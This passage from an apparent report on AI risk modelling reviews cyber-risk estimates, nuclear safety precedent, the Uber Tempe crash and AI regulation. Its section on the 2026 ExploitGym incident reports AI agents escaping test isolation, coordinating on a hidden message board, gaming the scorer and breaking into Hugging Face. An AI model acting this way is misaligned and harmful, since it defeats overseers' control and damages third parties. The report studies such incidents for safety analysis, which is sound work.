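A model of job losses would be easier to test in one respect, because governments regularly publish figures on employment and wages. But it is hard to know what those figures would have been without AI, since interest rates, trade and the age of the population also change. By the time the effect is clear enough to confirm the model, many people will already have lost their jobs.

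### How quickly the estimates age

SaferAI's estimates for "AI systems available in October 2025" depend on how well those systems did on two sets of hacking tasks. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved roughly 48% that autumn. Cybench's public leaderboard still showed a top score of 22.5%, so the team took the Claude Sonnet 4.5 figure from the developer's report.

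The second figure needed more guesswork. The best system with detailed results on BountyBench had found five software flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's ranking from easiest to hardest. The risk models needed a single level of difficulty that the AI could handle, so the team added the positions to get 113. It then counted up from the easiest flaw for as long as the running total stayed below that:

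1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

The risk models assume the AI can find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of them. The system had three attempts at each task, which makes it look more capable than it was. But nobody had published results for newer AI models, so the team thought it had probably underestimated what the best systems could do.

These figures do not reflect AI models released in 2026. They can be partly updated, because the experts estimated harm at several levels of AI capability. An analyst can look up a new AI model's score and use the matching estimate. This stops working once AI models can solve every task, since a much more capable system would then get the same score and estimate as its predecessor.

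Better tests alone don't solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues welcome more open-ended evaluations, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. But SaferAI's estimates depend only on Cybench and BountyBench, so experts would have to work out what a cyber range result implies for each factor before anyone could use it in the models.

The world outside the AI model changes too. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to steal its victims' data and lock their computers, but now increasingly just steals the data. A risk model with a step for locking computers would still produce a number for this group, but the number would describe an attack that the group now makes less often.

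Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are, then comparing the record with new incident reports, intelligence on criminal groups, and logs of how people use AI systems. Most participants thought a risk model should be updated after events such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, not only on a fixed schedule. These checks help people notice when an assumption is no longer true, but they don't make the risk model accurate.

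### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem. In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by H. W. Lewis to review its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's combination of fault trees and event trees sound and recommended using it more widely. However, they couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that the margins of error were much wider than those given in the study.

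The reviewers found that the study had too little data, used some incorrect statistical methods, and dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which could make its estimates too low. It also did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant, which could make the estimates too high. Nobody could say which errors were larger. Lewis agreed in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

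Lewis and colleagues also wrote that no set of fault trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, so analysts should aim to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They were not convinced that the study had shown this for fires and earthquakes. Where data were lacking, they recommended using the trees to map possible accidents without pressure to put a number on each one.

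The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. It also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the Commission responded to the review by disowning the executive summary and declaring the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable.

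Lewis and colleagues thought the study's most useful result was identifying disturbances to normal operation, small coolant leaks, and human error as important sources of risk. They complained that the Commission gave these too little attention in both its research and its regulation.

Six months later, in March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania combined all three. A fault interrupted the flow of water, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor's core melted. The mistake showed that operators can also make an accident worse, whereas Lewis and colleagues had stressed that the study gave them too little credit for preventing one.

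The accident supported the study's list of what to worry about, and the reviewers had singled out those items before it happened. It did much less to show whether the probabilities were right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a study's estimate of the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, a critic's estimate is 1 in 1,000, and a meltdown happens within the first 500 years of combined reactor operation. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time is about 5% if the study is right and 39% if the critic is. Someone who had been 90% confident in the study's estimate, and had thought the critic's was the only alternative, should now be about 53% confident in it.

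## What do the methods show when applied to real accidents?

After an accident, analysts can trace the full pathway to harm and check whether a risk model could have included each cause beforehand. Two accidents with AI systems have left detailed public records. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

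### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. One employee, whom Uber called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

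| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Is looking down, towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Is still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Is still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Is still looking down |
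| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Starts to slow gently and sounds an alert | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

Uber's automated driving system detected the pedestrian in good time but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object with no known direction. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

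To prevent violent stops for false alarms, Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and added the one-second delay. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within the braking limit, it slowed only gently and relied on the operator to intervene, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked when the system first classed the pedestrian as a bicycle. The car was then about 50 metres away and needed roughly 40 metres to stop within its braking limits. When the system registered an emergency, the car was about 22 metres away.

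The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at her, but it rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two employees in each car. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

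The driving system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against "automation complacency" (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works); the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

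### The crash as a fault tree

A fault tree for this crash would have an AND gate under the top event. The car hits a crossing pedestrian if the driving system fails to stop it, the operator fails to take over, and the Volvo's own braking fails.

Suppose the driving system fails in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters, the operator in 1 of 20, and the Volvo's braking in 1 of 5 (these figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the car hits someone once in 100,000 encounters. Switching off the Volvo's braking raises that to once in 20,000. The tree shows this cause clearly because one of the three barriers is missing.

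It represents the operator's distraction less well. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and each trip the system handles well gives an operator less reason to keep watching. If operators who trust the system fail to take over 1 time in 2 instead of 1 time in 20, the car hits someone once in 2,000 encounters. The operator's failure rate therefore depends on how well the driving system usually performs, the same kind of dependence as between the sepsis alarm and the hospital staff.

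The tree also doesn't explain why Uber removed a barrier, cut the second employee and left the recordings unwatched.

### CAST and the missing alert

CAST, or Causal Analysis using Systems Theory, is designed to analyse accidents that have already happened, using the same accident model as STPA. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The analyst maps the people and organisations involved, from the equipment up to government, and draws the control structure that connects them. The analyst then examines the key people in more detail, including the context of their decisions and any mistaken beliefs, before suggesting remedies.

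CAST sorts control flaws into three groups: safety constraints that a controller does not enforce, instructions carried out badly or late, and feedback that is missing, late or wrong. The table illustrates this approach using the NTSB's findings, but it is not a published CAST analysis.

| Controller | What went wrong | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Did not brake for the pedestrian | It discarded her earlier positions, and its braking rule relied on the operator |
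| Operator | Did not take over | She was looking at her phone, and no alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Managers of the test programme | Did not stop operators from using phones | They rarely checked recordings and had removed the second employee |
| Uber's self-driving division | Switched off the Volvo's braking without fully replacing it | It had no formal safety plan |
| State of Arizona | Let the tests go ahead without reviewing their safety | It had no approval process that would have given it the information |

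The second row contains a cause that the fault tree doesn't show. The system delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to act, but it sounded no alert when that second began. The fault tree represents the driving system and the operator as two separate boxes that both fail. The control structure has an arrow for feedback between them, and an analyst who checks it will find that the system gave the operator no feedback until it was too late.

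The NTSB's report also contains this fact, so CAST did not uncover it, but the method does change the emphasis. The NTSB picks out one probable cause and treats the company's failings as contributing factors, whereas CAST treats the operator as one controller among several. An employer who read only the probable cause might replace the operator and change nothing else. Uber went much further. It switched the Volvo's braking back on, put a second employee in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and began to phase out the one-second delay.

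According to Stanton and colleagues, drawing the control structure for CAST takes time and expertise, and the method assumes a hierarchy that real organisations don't always follow. They also think it suits technical failures better than complex human and organisational ones, a less favourable view than supporters of systems-theoretic methods usually take.

### Eight methods on one crash

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods so that they could recommend one to a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions. The eight included fault trees, bow-ties, CAST and AcciMap. An AcciMap is a diagram of decisions and events, arranged in levels from the road and vehicle up to government, with arrows between those that influenced one another.

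Their AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events, and extends well beyond the car to the lack of national and international standards for testing automated vehicles. They report that Uber moved its tests to Arizona after California revoked its vehicles' registrations and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to come. They drew up 21 possible recommendations, such as requiring permits for road tests and having two drivers take turns watching the road.

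The researchers compared the methods on six levels, and only AcciMap and CAST covered all of them. Bow-ties covered three, and most of the others covered four. AcciMap also did best overall on the remaining criteria, and the researchers recommended it.

The researchers rated the methods themselves and took two sets of criteria from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who devised AcciMap. They admit that AcciMap's good score against his theory of accidents is probably unsurprising. On the other hand, Stanton helped create one of the methods that scored lower than AcciMap. The more serious problem is that, for most of the eight methods, they found little or no evidence that different analysts would get the same results or that the method identifies the real causes.

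They also worked from incomplete facts because they relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and on news coverage. They wrote that the road had no lighting and suggested improving the lighting. According to the final report, five of the six nearby streetlights were working and lit the pedestrian's path well enough for the operator to see her. Even a method that covers every level of a system can lead analysts to recommend fixing a problem that did not exist if their facts are incomplete.

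### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second accident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it ran the test in isolated computing environments. To measure its models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work.

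Many agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They got out of their isolated environments and onto the internet, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and copied private code. OpenAI had not intended any of this.

The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had given them separate tasks. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), says that about 1,200 agents in separate environments communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any task in the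 test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheats.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own report gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using a message board in June |
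| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An internal service had stopped working, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the known gaps, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the test that day and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

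### Which method could have raised each cause

The reported causes can be matched with methods that might have identified them beforehand. These matches are interpretations made in hindsight, and neither OpenAI nor METR's team proposed them.

| Reported cause | Method | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The isolated environments all relied on a shared internal service | Fault tree | Which single failure would let an agent out? |
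| Models good at finding software flaws could reach that service, with cyber safeguards off | Forward pathway analysis | What could this ability do with this access? |
| Some test tasks may have been impossible | FMEA | How could a task fail, and what would the agent do then? |
| Leaders did not know about the message board | STPA | What must the people who can stop the test know? |
| Agents passed discoveries to one another | STPA, if the diagram includes links between agents | What else could influence each agent? |

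**Barriers.** OpenAI closed the known gaps on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July. In a fault tree, separate flaws in a service sit under an OR gate, so fixing one leaves the others in place. Nobody knew about these flaws, so an analyst could not have named them, but a box labelled "unknown flaw in the shared service" would have shown that the isolation depended on one part. OpenAI has since concluded that it needs several independent controls for each security objective.

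**Ability and access.** The second cause involves two risk sources that are much more dangerous together. A model that can find new software flaws is harmless in a sealed environment, and access to an internal service matters little if the model can't exploit it. Wisakanto and colleagues' optional study of pairs would be more likely to find this combination than their bottleneck analysis.

**Impossible tasks.** None of OpenAI's models has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An engineer doing an FMEA might well have listed "task has no solution" as a failure mode, but the obvious effect to record is that the model's score will be too low, which hardly seems dangerous. To see the danger, the engineer would also need to know that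 OpenAI's models rarely give up. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason about a task.

The match with STPA is closest on feedback. On 27 June responders learned that agents were using a message board. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of its existence and importance. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a generic AI company includes similar delays. But the alert on 27 June reached someone, who decided that the test could continue. More feedback would not have helped unless that person also had a reason to treat this behaviour as dangerous.

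Interaction between agents would have been the hardest cause to foresee. A control diagram shows only the connections its makers know about, and the message board was not part of OpenAI's design. An analyst would therefore probably have drawn one agent in one environment, or many agents with no connections between them.

The number of agents also changes the arithmetic. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that at least one succeeds is

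1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Without communication, one or two agents would get out on average. With a message board, a single success can become available to all 1,200.

In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. By the same calculation, if that lowered each agent's chance of trying from 10% to 0.1%, there would still be a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents tried.

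### When the test is the dangerous operation

Published work had described parts of this pathway well before July 2026. The EU's Code covers loss of control, access to other AI systems and running many copies in parallel. Barrett and Baum's 2016 fault tree includes failed containment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes how agents accept one another's mistakes.

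Other models could not represent the accident at OpenAI. SaferAI's cyberattack models start from the number of human attackers. There were none at OpenAI, so the models would give an expected harm of zero. They are models of deliberate misuse, so this is not an error, but a company that relied only on such models would have missed the accident.

A thorough test of dangerous abilities creates dangerous conditions. The Code requires evaluators to match a skilled misuser, which gives them a reason to switch off safeguards and let the model try hard. But the Codex team made repeated testing one of its safeguards, and the Code treats tests as a source of evidence about risk. An analyst who sees testing only in these ways has little reason to draw a pathway to harm that begins with a test.

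OpenAI had considered part of the danger. Its controls on the test environment were meant, among other things, to prevent unauthorised connections to outside networks. The company says these controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that it did not expect the agents to coordinate.

The Tempe crash also happened during a test. The developer had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking for the test, which then depended heavily on the operator. OpenAI had likewise switched off the cyber safeguards for its test, which then depended heavily on an isolated environment. Both the operator and the environment were weaker barriers than they looked. Two accidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they give developers a practical reason to do a hazard analysis of their own tests and to repeat it whenever they remove a safeguard.

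### The problem of hindsight

Every cause in both accidents fits a category in at least one of the methods, but that is weak evidence for the methods because their categories are so broad. For example, after almost any accident in a large organisation, an investigator can find somebody who lacked a piece of information.

To find out whether a flaw predicts accidents, an investigator has to look for it both in tests that ended in accidents and in tests that ended well. As an invented example, suppose 1% of tests end in an accident, and feedback is missing in 95% of those tests and 90% of the rest. An investigator who studied only the accidents would find missing feedback nearly every time and might call it a major cause. But a test with missing feedback would have about a 1.1% chance of ending in an accident, compared with 1% for all tests.

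Records from before an accident are better evidence of what could have been foreseen than a diagram drawn afterwards. Uber's training course included pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators reported meeting such pedestrians. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The company therefore knew about both hazards and could have combined them in a fault tree. It lacked a person or procedure to carry this knowledge from the training course and the disciplinary files into the design of the test.

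Even these records look clearer now than they did at the time. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". The staff on duty in June did not know which alerts mattered, though this is clear to anyone reading the timeline today. One of the independent investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If someone who studies AI misbehaviour closely was surprised, it is hard to be confident that a routine hazard analysis would have described the whole pathway.

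Repeating an accident with one cause changed gives firmer evidence. Thatcham's closed-course test did this for the Volvo's braking. OpenAI did something similar when it ran one of its automatic review systems on records of the agents' actions and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, and an alert does not stop a test by itself, as happened with the alert in June.

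Investigators have to reconstruct a management decision from documents and interviews because they can't rerun it in this way. That takes time and access. The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the Tempe crash. METR's team had six days and concentrated on the agents, so OpenAI is the main public source on which of its staff knew what.

METR has called for independent root cause investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted AI companies to give a neutral investigator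 the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. Until a company does so, an outsider attempting a CAST analysis can map only the parts of the control structure that the company has chosen to describe.

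## Who must model the risks of AI, and who does?

Laws in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to write down how they manage risk before an accident happens. The European Union sets out this duty in detail and includes risk modelling in it, but does not specify a method.

### What the EU asks for

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A company can show that it complies by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or by other means. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

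| Step | What the company commits to do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Develop scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified | How many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are "appropriate" |
| Modelling (Measure 3.3) | Build on those scenarios with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" | Which method to use |
| Estimation (Measure 3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
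| Acceptance (Measure 4.1) | Set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Where to draw the line |
| Reporting (Commitment 7) | Give a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies | Very little, since only national security law can justify redactions |

If a company decides that a risk isn't acceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, then go through the steps again.

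The acceptance step depends only partly on the risk model. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, the company has to define tiers by what its AI model can do, and it can add risk estimates but doesn't have to. A company could estimate a 3% annual chance of a grid failure and still base its decision on whether the AI model can complete a certain hacking task. The estimate is still useful, because the company must take its analysis into account and justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. A good risk model would provide that justification by showing why an AI model below the tier is unlikely to get an attacker into the control room.

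The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes pairing capability triggers with safety benchmarks, and reserving the most expensive tests for models that are very capable or meant for high-risk uses. A regulator would learn more about the model this way, but still couldn't use a second test score to trace what happens after the model answers.

The report to the AI Office must include the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, the company has to update the report. For its most capable models, it generally has to do so every six months anyway. These rules address the problem of outdated estimates, provided the company notices when an assumption has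 failed.

However, a company doesn't have to complete a full assessment until it is about to put a model on the market. During development, the Code requires continuous assessment but allows lighter evaluations at points the company chooses. The detailed scenarios for a new model may therefore not exist when the company runs its most dangerous tests, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

### What counts as "state of the art"

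The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Code doesn't specify a method of risk modelling, so a company can't tell from the text whether six flowcharts would be enough or it needs a simulation with expert estimates.

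Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose a way to decide. Their policy memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy organisation. They argue that companies' own practice can't settle the question, because then nothing would ever go beyond best practice. The wider community of experts has to settle it, and anyone can put forward a method. They propose three tests:

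- **Availability:** companies can actually carry out the method.
- **Proportionality:** the method strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding methods justified where the risk is high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability:** people outside the company can check the claims made for the method.

The memo doesn't settle which methods pass its tests, but the tests are easy to apply. STPA is available, since Google's engineers have used it on some of their most complex systems. SaferAI has published its cyberattack models, so outsiders can check them. A company's private method, described in one paragraph of a report, would fail on verifiability even if it worked well.

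Proportionality is much harder to apply because it requires knowing how effective each method is. Nobody has run a fair trial of these methods on AI systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited. Peer review can confirm that a method is sound and clearly described, but this doesn't show that it finds more hazards than a cheaper one.

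The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo, recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to judge effectiveness. The Office would also collect evidence from companies, academics and others, assess it with help from a panel of independent scientists, and keep a register of the methods that currently qualify.

This is a proposal and has no legal force. Several of the memo's co-authors, including Chin, Papadatos and Wisakanto, have developed methods that could be listed on such a register. That is a good reason for somebody else to assess the methods, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

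### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, evaluation by outside experts, and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. Mondaq does not list risk modelling among the topics.

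In October the Commission turned to the incidents in which AI agents under test had attacked other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

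If the official is right, the law begins to apply when containment fails, which is late for a duty to foresee how it might fail. A company could still model the risks of its own tests, but the regulator would have little basis for checking that work until something had gone wrong.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Formal investigations remained possible.

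Incident reports could help test companies' risk models. The Code requires a company to describe the chain of events that led to a serious incident, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office could compare each final report with the scenarios the company wrote beforehand. Even a few dozen comparisons would show how often companies foresee the pathways that lead to real accidents, which nobody currently knows.

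### California and New York

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding law in California, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The framework would therefore cover a coding agent working on a company's own software, like the one Carlucci and colleagues analysed. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety protocols that large developers write and publish themselves.

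California's approach differs from the EU's mainly in letting developers set their own standard. A signatory of the EU's Code has to model its risks and use state-of-the-art methods. In California, the state can fine a developer for breaking the promises in its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little, since a company can hardly break a promise to trace pathways to harm if it never made one.

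The penalties also differ. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

California's law requires developers to publish their frameworks. Under the EU's Code, a company gives its full framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

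### What developers' frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, which draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Risk modelling matters in two of the four areas assessed. A company should model how each risk turns into harm when it identifies risks, and use that model to justify its thresholds when it analyses them.

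| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column scores an imaginary company that copied the best practice found at any of the twelve. It would get 75% for governance but only 39% for analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow ways of running a risk committee from other industries, but that methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed.

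They want each threshold for a model's capabilities paired with one for its safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model doubles beginners' success at some laboratory task, its filters will block at least 90% of requests for help with that task (these figures are invented). The company needs a risk model to explain why 90% is enough. If thousands of people would try, and each could rephrase a blocked request and try again, even 99% might be too low.

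The frameworks rarely let readers check this kind of reasoning. They typically set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards that would follow, but many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. Some measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

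The scores cover only what companies promise in a published document, so a company that modelled its risks thoroughly in private would get no credit. They also record whether a commitment is present, but not how good it is. SaferAI researchers helped write the standard they applied, although they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can disagree with them.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* gives a more favourable impression. It found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures it examined. The two results are compatible because a company can mention a practice without committing to anything specific.

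Some developers' documents do trace the steps to a harm. OpenAI's analysis of Codex does so for a model far less capable than today's. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in follows a pathway in much more detail, but the company wrote it after the harm had happened. Magic's limit on how much cheaper a model may make an attack is more precise than most, but it is still a threshold and doesn't describe who would carry out the attack or which barriers might stop them.

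### From a risk model to a safety case

A developer that has traced the pathways to harm still has to argue that its system is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument for that conclusion, backed by evidence. Analysts build a risk model to find out how harm could happen, and a safety case to defend a decision, such as releasing a model or running a test.

Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on. Each one breaks a pathway in a different way:

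- **Inability:** the model can't perform a step that the pathway requires. OpenAI rated the Codex weapons scenario improbable for this reason.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful action.

If OpenAI had written a safety case for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, it could not have argued with much confidence that its models were unable to cause harm, because the test was meant to find out how well they could attack software. An alignment argument would have needed evidence that the models would solve the tasks as intended instead of looking for the answers. That leaves a control argument, so the whole safety case would have depended on the shared service behind the isolated environments having no serious flaw.

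A risk model with numbers can also show how strong the evidence for a safeguard needs to be. Suppose a company will accept an expected harm of at most $10 million a year, and its risk model contains three pathways (the figures are invented):

| Pathway | Expected harm per year | Does the new filter affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9 million | Yes |
| B | $6 million | Yes |
| C | $3 million | No |
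| **Total** | **$18 million** | |

The filter has to prevent $8 million of the $15 million of harm from pathways A and B, so the safety case must show that it prevents at least 53% of that harm. If the analysts had missed pathway C, they would have estimated the total at $15 million, and the filter would have had to prevent only $5 million, or 33%. A filter that prevented 40% of the harm would then have passed, although the true total would still be $12 million. A missing pathway therefore weakens a safety case, and testing the filter cannot reveal that weakness.

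Test results also feed back into the risk model. If tests show the filter prevents only 40% of the harm, the analysts put that figure into the risk model and the company looks for another barrier. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes a similar cycle. The provider tracks each type of hazard throughout the system's life, assigns safeguards and tests to it, and links the evidence to its claims in an assurance case that also states the remaining risk. It revises the case whenever it retrains the AI model or the operating conditions change.

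The report that signatories give to the AI Office includes both the results of the risk modelling, which describe the pathways to harm, and the company's justification for proceeding, which serves as a safety case. A regulator can therefore check whether the justification addresses every pathway the company found.

### How much should developers publish?

Outsiders can't check a risk model from a summary. Readers can question the odd change in OpenAI's rating of the Codex weapons scenario only because Khlaaf and colleagues published the ratings before and after the proposed limits on use. If they had reported only that safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, readers would not have seen the change.

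Publication also lets outsiders follow changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. When a company doesn't publish its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lower standard.

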